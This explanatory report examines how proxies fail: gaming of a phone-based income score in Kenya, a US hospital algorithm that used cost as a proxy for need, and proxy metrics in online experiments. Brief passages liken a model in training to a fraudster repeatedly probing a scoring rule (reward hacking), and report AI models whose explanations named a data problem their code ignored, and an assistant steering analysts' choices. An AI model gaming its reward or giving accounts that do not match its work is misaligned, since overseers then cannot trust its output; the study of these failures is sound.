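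To measure how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, the researchers first observed people in weeks when their phone use did not affect their pay. In other weeks they offered each person a randomly chosen amount to change one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call received. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones, presumably because someone else has to make them. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to manipulate their behaviour as those at the 10th.

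The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner", and similar rewards for other traits. Some participants learned only which trait would earn the reward. Others also saw the weights and could use a calculator to work out how much a change in behaviour would earn them.

The ordinary formula for income, fitted with lasso, paid 0.63 shillings for each outgoing call, deducted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The strategy-robust formula paid 0.54 for each outgoing call and deducted 0.11 for each text sent. It replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, a measure that was somewhat harder to manipulate.

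Averaged over all the traits, the payments missed their targets by these amounts:

| Typical error in payments | Ordinary formula | Strategy-robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Weights published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23%. Replacing the hidden ordinary formula with a published strategy-robust one increased the error by 9.3%. When both formulas were public, the strategy-robust one had 11% lower error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

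For income alone, the errors when the formulas were published were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Phone use was a poor guide to income anyway, explaining only about 3% of the variation. The other targets included the number of texts participants had sent in an early week. Current texting should predict that number well, and anyone can appear to have sent more texts then by sending more now. Much of the average gain probably came from targets like this, since the researchers' model predicted that gaming would do far more damage for the average target than for income.

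The app recorded what participants did, so they had to send the texts, whereas a family assessed by a PMT can easily lie to a visitor. People also have more reason to learn the formula for a benefit that lasts for years than for a week's reward of a few dollars.

The usual alternative, which many companies use, is to keep refitting an ordinary formula as behaviour changes, but this also has serious problems. In one of the researchers' simulations, the weights swung back and forth without settling. In another, based on the Kenyan data, refitting came close to the strategy-robust result after about four rounds and then got worse. A lender could do four rounds in a month, but Indonesia holds its targeting census only every three or four years, so four rounds there would take more than a decade.

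To use the method, a government would need to know how readily families hide or change each trait. It could add questions at random, as Indonesia did, and compare the answers with sales records. Asking people to guess is cheaper but less accurate. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond, the answers implied estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change, and these had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured values.

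### Hiding the formula or publishing it

The Nairobi experiment gives some support for keeping the formula secret. When participants knew the weights, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid. When they did not, 39% were, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Participants who didn't know the weights still tried to look like high earners, but they often guessed wrongly what high earners do.

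Secrecy works less well against someone who can make many attempts. Björkegren and colleagues describe how a fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in one day. A model in training is probably closer to the fraudster than to a family that applies once, because it makes a vast number of attempts and receives a score for each. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests that hiding how a reward is calculated would offer little protection.

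It also matters who knows the formula. In Colombia the people who learned it controlled the data, so keeping it secret from families would not have stopped them. Camacho and Conover later needed the formula to find scores that the recorded answers could not have produced. They also found some evidence that the jump at the cutoff was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers, which suggests that outside scrutiny discourages cheating.

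Keeping a formula secret hurts the families harmed by its errors. Kenya's health authority did not disclose the weights behind its premiums, so reporters had to rebuild the formula to discover that it overstated the means of most of the poorest households. Someone with a high bill could not see which answer had raised it. Björkegren and colleagues point out that secrecy conflicts with public demands for an explanation, and that European Union law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

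Officials can disclose different amounts to different people. They could show each family its recorded answers and how each one affected the result, give independent auditors the full formula, and keep the weights from data-entry staff until the interviews are over. This would limit gaming but not end it, because families could still compare their answers and results to work out some of the weights. The 9.3% increase in error in the phone experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy from disclosure can be tolerable, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a formula based on house visits.

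A payment or charge that varies gradually would also reduce the reward for a single lie. In the simplified Kenyan example, hiding a phone saves the farming couple about 82 shillings a month, whereas one point at Colombia's cutoff could decide whether a family got subsidised insurance. But under a gradual scale, almost everyone could gain from a false answer, not just families near a cutoff.

The effect of secrecy on job choices is less clear. Pritadrajati notes that people who cannot tell how a formula works may give up trying to influence it, or may avoid any work that could count against them, and that there is little evidence on which is more common.

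## A US hospital programme: cost of care as a proxy for need

A proxy can fail even when nobody games it and the predictions are accurate. Many US hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The software predicted patients' costs well but underestimated how ill Black patients were.

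The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. By industry estimates, US health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

### A good prediction of the wrong quantity

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical costs for the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

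A model's label, or target variable, is the quantity it learns to predict. Here the label was cost, while the latent goal was the patient's need for care. In a proxy means test (PMT), the label is consumption, and most audits accept it as the measure of welfare. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the label itself, because they had health records as well as bills for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared patients with the same score.

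| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

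The researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. These measurements are the strongest evidence in the study because they depend less on a doctor's judgement than a count of diagnosed conditions does, though somebody still has to order the test. At the same score, Black patients' diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe, and their cholesterol was higher. Going by earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

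The two results fit together because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors, but they cannot tell from their data how much each one matters.

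Black patients averaged 1.9 active conditions and White patients 1.2, so Black patients' scores should have been much higher. Their average score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. Their care also cost more on average, at $8,442 compared with $7,540. A simpler audit that compared only average scores and costs would have missed the problem, and might have concluded that the software slightly favoured Black patients.

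The industry's own test could not reveal the fault either, because the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A chatbot developer who checks a reward model only against more ratings from the same reviewers would presumably miss the reviewers' shared biases in the same way. That comparison is an inference, and the hospital already had blood tests as a separate measure of the goal, while the developer may have no equivalent.

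### Better predictions of cost, worse predictions of need

When the label is wrong, giving a model more information can make it worse at finding the people it is meant to find. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses and each needs $10,000 of care a year. One gets all of it, but the other lives far from a clinic and gets only $6,000 worth. A model that predicts spending from diagnoses alone would predict $8,000 for both. If it also used last year's spending, it would predict $10,000 for the first patient and $6,000 for the second.

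| Average squared error (in thousands of dollars, squared) | Measured against cost | Measured against need |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | 4 | 4 |
| Diagnoses and past spending | 0 | 8 |

The second model predicts cost perfectly, and ranks the patient with poor access far below an equally ill one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general result that covers this case. When an analyst adds an input to a model of the proxy, the average squared error on the true goal changes by

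V − 2C

V is the variance of the new predictions among people who had the same prediction under the simpler model, and C is the covariance of those new predictions with the goal. In the example, V is 4, and C is 0 because both patients need the same care, so the error rises by 4. An extra input therefore helps only if the differences it creates in the predictions follow the goal closely enough. If the label differs from the goal only by random noise, more information generally helps, as analysts usually assume.

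Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on data released by Obermeyer's team, which described artificial patients resembling real ones. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 inputs and the other using only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic traits. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A hospital that can only predict cost can therefore choose patients better by leaving out some inputs, but someone has to work out which inputs reflect access to care and which reflect illness.

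### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer's team also changed the label. They trained three models in the same way, one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Found among the top 3% of patients | Model of total cost | Model of avoidable cost | Model of chronic conditions |
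|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all costs | 16.5% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of all avoidable costs | 18.7% | 21.5% | 18.2% |
| Share of all active chronic conditions | 10.5% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Black patients as a share of the group | 14.1% | 21.0% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, as expected, so the table doesn't show which label is right. But the model that predicted chronic conditions found 41% more of the illness than the total-cost model, and almost as much of the avoidable cost. Avoidable cost matters because care management does not lower spending overall. It mainly prevents the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital whose main aim was to avoid expensive emergencies therefore had little reason to prefer total cost.

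The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. They used the patients' actual conditions, which nobody could have known when the software produced its scores, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a real model could do.

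Optum repeated the analysis and got the same results, but called the conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. In the study, Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked people at random from each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors therefore seem to have corrected very little of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who could join.

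The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a remedy. In its national data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The inputs and training method stayed the same. Part of the remaining excess may come from the cost still in the index, and part may be regression towards the mean, since a formula that leaves out race tends to underestimate illness in a group that is sicker than average.

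The number of chronic conditions a patient has is also a proxy for need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical data miss illness among people who receive poor care or struggle to get any, so a count of diagnoses may still understate need in the same groups. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assumed that these were the ones with the greatest needs. But a patient with five stable conditions might gain less from a dedicated nurse than a patient with one uncontrolled condition. Checking the assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally with places assigned by lottery.

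### The tools since 2019

After the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports. Milliman, which sells competing risk models, tested its own for racial bias in 2020 using similar measures, although a vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence that the product is fair. Its models already left out past costs, to avoid high scores for patients whose spending reflected poor care rather than illness. That choice fits what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later found.

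In February 2024, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). Many developers still sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer did not say how many hospitals used the algorithms.

Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict. He also proposed testing the predictions on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. This would not require companies to reveal their formulas. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests for free.

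Hospitals may now face less legal pressure. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the US health department issued a final rule in 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another even though it treats everyone alike on paper. Software that never uses race but gives Black patients scores that are too low seems to fit that description, so the change probably makes such software harder to challenge under Title VI.

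### How data scientists settle on a label

The manufacturer need not have intended any of this, because cost was a reasonable choice by industry standards. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, to learn how such choices come about. Bricolage means making something from whatever is to hand. The interviewees usually started from the data they had and adjusted the label until it seemed good enough, rather than defining a concept first and then collecting data to measure it.

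They weighed five criteria. *Validity* is how well the label captures the concept, and *predictability* is how accurately a model can predict the label. *Simplicity* is how easy the label is to explain and maintain, *portability* is whether it will work at other institutions, and *resources* are what is needed to obtain it. Guerdan and colleagues did not rate the hospital's three labels, so the entries below are inferences from Obermeyer's study.

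| | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Weak: mixes illness with access to care | Better: close to what the programme prevents, but still depends on who goes to hospital | Better: close to illness, but misses undiagnosed disease |
| Predictability | Good | Good | Good |
| Simplicity | One sum of money | Needs a rule for which costs count | Needs a list of conditions and a rule for when one is active |
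| Portability | High: insurers everywhere record it | High if others adopt the same rule | Fairly high, though doctors may record diagnoses differently |
| Resources | Very low: already in the claims | Low | Moderate: someone has to define and check the conditions |

Total cost is a more convenient label than the alternatives, but a less valid measure of need. The extra work of using the others was not prohibitive, since the manufacturer counted chronic conditions for millions of patients when asked.

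When a label fell short on one of the criteria, the data scientists used five strategies to repair or replace it.

*Piggybacking* means reusing a label or measure from earlier projects, as hospital software developers did when they followed one another in predicting cost. It saves time but can also repeat a mistake. One team building an essay grader used the most common accuracy measure in its field. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark of six, because keeping to marks from two to five made it more accurate on average. Some students submitted as many as 60 attempts trying to get a perfect score.

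*Composing* means combining several outcomes into one label, as the manufacturer did with its index of health and cost. One interviewee wanted to measure students' work ethic, so they predicted school grades from test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work habits. Composite labels can be hard to defend. Another interviewee gave up a combined measure of student engagement because colleagues distrusted it whenever it showed that their new features had not helped.

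In *swapping*, the data scientist replaces one outcome with another. *Refining* changes the details of a definition. One interviewee refined a definition of diabetes in dogs over 20 to 30 rounds with a vet, who looked for animals that the current rules had misclassified. They accepted that about 10% of cases would remain wrong.

*Bridging* uses a measure that is easy to collect in place of one that is hard to collect, and checks the first against the second wherever both exist. A developer of maths software wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a few schools. The team trained a model to predict those scores from how pupils handled an early lesson, then used its predictions for the other pupils. A PMT does the same, with consumption as the measure that is hard to collect.

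### When the easiest label to predict wins

The interviewees did not hold all five criteria to the same standard. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5.) Nobody described a similar minimum for validity. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because predictive accuracy is a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. In several projects they found signs that people gradually relaxed their demands on validity to get better predictions or a simpler label, which they call standard erosion.

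A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes first tried heart disease, which proved hard to predict. The researcher then switched to kidney disease, which the available blood measurements predicted much better. But those measurements were closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so the model's predictions may have partly repeated its inputs. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have worried more about a model intended for use in a clinic.

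The easiest label to predict can be the least valid one. A model predicts best when the label closely resembles its inputs, and such a label may add little information about the goal beyond what the inputs already contain. The hospital software had some of this weakness, since it predicted future costs partly from past costs. But predictability does not fully explain why developers chose cost, because Obermeyer's team could predict all three labels reasonably well. Convenience and custom probably mattered at least as much.

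Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion before they start. They reject the stricter rule of fixing the label in advance, because the interviewees often discovered problems only by working with the data. For the hospital, a minimum standard for validity could have been that patients with equal scores should have similar blood test results, whatever their race. The proposal is sensible but untested. The interviews also cannot show how often standards erode, because the researchers recruited fifteen people, most of them experienced, through their own professional networks.

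*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a partial check for teams that have no equivalent of a blood test. It tests whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts an outcome it ought not to predict. In a university admissions example, the test established this when the unwanted outcome was gender but not when it was race. A failure to establish it is inconclusive, and the test can only examine unwanted outcomes that someone has thought to name.

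Other faults come from how the data were collected. One interviewee had a model that accurately predicted the results of coeliac disease tests, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, but the hospital planned to use the model on everyone. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

Care programmes can also distort the records. If extra care works, the patients who received it look healthier the next year, and a model may learn that similar patients need no help. Obermeyer's team checked for this and found no large effect. When the effect is large, analysts can often correct for it by training the model only on patients who did not receive the extra care.

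In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether AI models make this correction when asked to write prediction software. On the health care task, six models tested in August 2026 never did so without a hint, and five newer ones did so in 2% of their answers. In 40% of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it. When the request explained how the predictions would inform decisions and how those decisions affected outcomes, the newer models almost always made the correction.

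The experiment did not cover the choice between labels such as cost and illness. But Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour. If an assistant suggested cost because most earlier projects had used it, perhaps few analysts would object.

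## Online services: choosing a proxy by its record in past experiments

Obermeyer's team exposed the fault in the cost label by comparing it with blood tests that hospitals already had. Online companies can also check a proxy by changing their product for some users, chosen at random, and seeing whether the proxy and the goal change together. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports that Netflix runs thousands of such experiments a year.

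In an A/B test, a company randomly divides users into groups, called arms, and shows one arm the current version of its service and another a changed version. Its north star metric measures the outcome it cares about, such as whether subscribers stay. But as Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, a test usually lasts only one or two weeks, and most changes affect retention too slightly to detect in that time. Teams therefore judge changes by metrics that respond faster, such as clicks or viewing time.

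A fast metric can improve while the service gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts had become more useful relative to the search results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so a team that judged the test by those goals would have launched the version with the bug.

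Kohavi and colleagues found a better metric by splitting the monthly number of queries into parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of a test fixes the number of users, and queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. Bing instead made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, because satisfied people should come back more often. The argument is sensible, but only experiments can show how closely the metric follows loyalty.

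### Why a correlation across users is not enough

Subscribers who click a lot may also renew more often, but this does not show that making people click more will make them renew. Suppose a streaming service tests sensational titles on 1,000 subscribers, and that we somehow know what the same people would have done with plain titles. (The figures are invented.)

| Subscribers | Number | Who clicks often? | Renew with plain titles | Renew with sensational titles |
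|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 400 | Everyone, with either kind of title | 360 | 340 |
| Curious | 200 | Everyone, but only with sensational titles | 120 | 80 |
| Uninterested | 400 | Nobody | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 with plain titles, 600 with sensational ones | 660 | 600 |

With plain titles, 90% of frequent clickers renew, compared with 50% of everyone else. With sensational titles, 70% of frequent clickers renew, compared with 45% of everyone else. Frequent clickers are more likely to renew in both cases. But although the sensational titles increase the number of frequent clickers by half, 60 fewer people renew.

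Medical statisticians call a proxy a "surrogate", and they call this problem the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

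The paradox can arise when the treatment also harms the goal directly, as disappointing films do here, or when a third factor, such as enthusiasm, drives both the surrogate and the goal. It can also arise when the treatment improves the surrogate for some people but affects the goal for others.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have none on the true outcome, and a test for one effect should serve as a valid test for the other. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, gives his main condition, which amounts to

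P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In words, once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a person received doesn't help you predict the outcome. Clicks fail this test in the example, because frequent clickers renew at 90% under one version and 70% under the other. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

However, this comparison is flawed because the sensational titles change who clicks frequently. Although randomisation makes the two arms alike at the start, the frequent clickers in one arm are not comparable with those in the other. Even if the titles had not affected anybody's decision to renew, the frequent clickers would have included the 200 curious subscribers, 60% of whom renew. The renewal rate among frequent clickers would then have fallen from 90% to 80%, and the titles would wrongly seem to have made people who click a lot less likely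 to renew.

Comparing whole experiments is safer. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether patients with a better surrogate live longer from whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. In 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable tumour after initial drug treatment relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But the treatments' effects on tumour clearance explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death. Critics pointed out that the trials were few and compared very different treatments, so the 3% is imprecise, though even the top of its confidence interval was only 25%.

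Doctors can also weaken the link by using the surrogate to decide treatment. If they give stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may end up doing as well as the others. A streaming service would create the same problem if it offered discounts to subscribers who had stopped clicking.

### Separating true effects from noise

A company with hundreds of past tests can ask the second of Buyse's questions about its own metrics. The obvious method is to plot each test's effect on the proxy against its effect on the north star. But the measured effects contain sampling error, and the errors are related because both metrics come from the same users. If one arm happens to get more enthusiasts, its clicks and renewals will both look better. Even a series of tests that changed nothing would therefore make the two metrics appear to move together. Across many tests,

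covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives an artificial example in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The errors have twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7, so the measured effects have a correlation of about (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 0.53.

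Their method first estimates the size and correlation of the errors from differences between users within each test. It then treats the true effects in all the tests as draws from one shared distribution, and finds the distribution that would produce the recorded results once the errors are added. Finally, it rates each proxy by how well its *measured* effect in a new test should follow the *true* effect on the north star:

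quality = r / √(1 + error variance / variance of true effects on the proxy)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal. A proxy can score badly because it is poorly aligned with the goal (a low r) or because it is insensitive, meaning that noise hides the effects on it. Larger tests have less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, applied this to 307 tests of a recommendation system. They chose three metrics by hand and combined them with weights that maximised quality. In the table, agreement measures how often a metric and the north star had the same significant result, minus how often they contradicted each other. Higher scores are better.

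| | Tests with a significant result | Agreement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Weighted combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The combination did better than its parts on agreement and quality, but an older way of combining the metrics came close, scoring 0.61 on agreement and 0.28 on quality. A quality of 0.30 is also low. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, as the researchers' model assumes, the proxy's measured effect and the north star's true effect would have the same sign only about 60% of the time at that quality. Many of the mismatches would involve effects close to zero, where a mistake does little harm.

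Bibaut and colleagues measured the effect of the noise at Netflix. Across 96 comparisons, the line relating effects on a short-term metric to effects on a long-term one was about 50% steeper with one million users per test than with 15 million. Subtracting the estimated noise typically reduced the error in the covariance by about 63%.

Better estimates do not always lead to a better choice of proxy, though. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, gives an example with two candidates. The true covariance with the north star is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. Shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4, which brings the measured figures to 2.0 and 1.2 and gives A a lead of 0.8. Subtracting the errors reduces the lead to its true value of 0.2, but the uncertainty from the limited number of tests stays the same, so the company would need sixteen times as many tests to rank the two as reliably as before.

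Provenzano studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate metrics at the online retailer Zalando. In simulations based on this data, the uncorrected method ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time, while the most aggressive correction did so only 64% of the time. A mild correction for noise in the proxy alone did best, at 85%. The noise was informative because metrics related across Zalando's customers also tended to move together in experiments.

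Click-bait would produce the opposite pattern, in which customers who click more also buy more, but the company's changes that raise clicks lower purchases. A company can tell which pattern it has by measuring the proxy on a random half of each test's customers and the north star on the other half, so that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Provenzano's evidence comes from one company. On real experiments held back for testing, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant, although the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulations.

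### Sensitive metrics and aligned ones

As is common, the most sensitive of the three metrics in the Google table was not the one that agreed best with the north star. Zito and colleagues plotted 70 metrics from more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system and found the same inverse relationship between sensitivity and agreement with the north star. Actions that are easy to influence, such as clicks, tend to be weaker predictors of whether people will keep using the service.

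They searched for combinations of metrics that could not be made more sensitive without making them less aligned, or vice versa, and chose one as the proxy. Over the next six months, the company ran more than 500 related experiments. The proxy detected effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star showed a significant effect, the proxy had already detected one 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term north star.

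In these tests, the proxy and the long-term north star never moved significantly in opposite directions, and the researchers say such conflicts occurred in fewer than 1% of experiments elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it does not mean that the proxy was right 99% of the time. The north star was replaced because it rarely gives a significant result, so most of the proxy's mistakes would not show up as contradictions. The stronger evidence is that when the north star was inconclusive, its average effect still tended to be positive where the proxy was positive.

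Zito and colleagues also advise companies to try improving the experiment before building a proxy. If a test runs longer, includes more people, or counts only those who encountered the change, the north star may be sensitive enough to use directly.

### Blending the proxy with the north star

Often a company has both numbers at the end of a test, and they disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average whose weights depend on the size of the test:

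blended effect = a × (measured effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (measured effect on north star)

The company launches the change if the blended effect is significantly above zero. Chou chooses the weights that produce the largest expected gain in the north star. For reasonably large tests, they are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects across past tests, and Ω contains those of the two metrics across individual users. Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effect with the north star's true effect, n is the number of users per arm, and z is the threshold for significance. The term with Ω penalises noise and shrinks as n grows. In an infinitely large test, all the weight goes to the north star.

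In Chou's main simulation, true effects have a variance of 1 on the proxy and 0.01 on the north star, with a covariance of 0.08 (a correlation of 0.8). The variances across users are 25 and 16, with a covariance of 8, and z is 1.645. For 2,000 users per arm, (1 + z²) × 2/n comes to 0.0037. Multiplying Ω by this and adding Σ gives two equations for the unscaled weights p (proxy) and s (north star):

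1.093p + 0.110s = 0.08

0.110p + 0.069s = 0.01

The solution is about p = 0.070 and s = 0.034. Dividing each by their sum gives the proxy a weight of 0.67. With 20,000 users per arm, the same calculation gives the proxy a weight of 0.11.

A hypothetical change appears to raise the proxy by 1.0 and lower the north star by 0.1, each equal to one standard deviation of the true effects on that metric.

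| | 2,000 users per arm | 20,000 users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the proxy | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Weight on the north star | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Blended effect | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Blended effect needed to launch | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Decision | Launch | Do not launch |

In the smaller test, the north star's standard error is 0.13, so the fall of 0.1 could easily be chance. In the larger test, the standard error is 0.04, and the fall is hard to dismiss as chance. The weights also depend on the units. In this simulation, effects on the proxy vary ten times as much as effects on the north star, so the proxy considerably affects the result even with a weight of 0.11.

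Chou also shows that a larger test can make a proxy-only rule worse. Because the correlation is not perfect, a change with no true effect on the north star will still have a true effect on the proxy, typically about 0.6 in either direction with these parameters. Larger tests detect more of the positive effects, so the company launches more changes that do nothing for its goal. The probability of this error works out at about 34% with 2,000 users per arm and 45% with 20,000, whereas a rule based on the north star alone keeps it at 5%. The blended rule falls between the two and improves as the test grows.

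At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 tests with 50 treatment arms. The north star was "plays" and the proxy was "clicks", which come earlier and respond more readily. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. At the median size of five million users per arm, the best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays. Below about two million, the best blend was clicks alone, and at 25 million, plays had about 90% of the weight.

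By Chou's calculations, blending the two metrics had a higher expected return than using either alone at every size in the data. Clicks, the proxy, also beat plays, the north star, at every size, so ignoring the proxy would have been worse than ignoring the north star. These returns come from the fitted model, and a fairer test would apply the rule to new experiments. Plays are also only a stand-in for lasting engagement, and adjusting the weights cannot correct for cases where the two differ.

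### Engagement and what people say they want

That last problem can matter a lot on social media. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, watch a video or stay for at least two minutes, among other actions. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a list of the newest posts. If time spent were the north star, those tests would have shown engagement to be a good proxy.

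In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users to judge tweets collected for them in February 2023. Each user saw the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed, all in random order. They answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations.

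| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Users' feelings towards their political opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices to the newest tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the newest. A company that looked only at the average would have missed this. The hospital software's accurate cost predictions hid its fault in much the same way.

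Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by users' answers. This list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy, at least if the goal includes what is good for public debate. Favouring the less hostile of equally wanted tweets reduced hostility without making the list more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

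The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study covered only a single point in time. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. The audit is therefore better evidence about what people wanted to see than about lasting harm.

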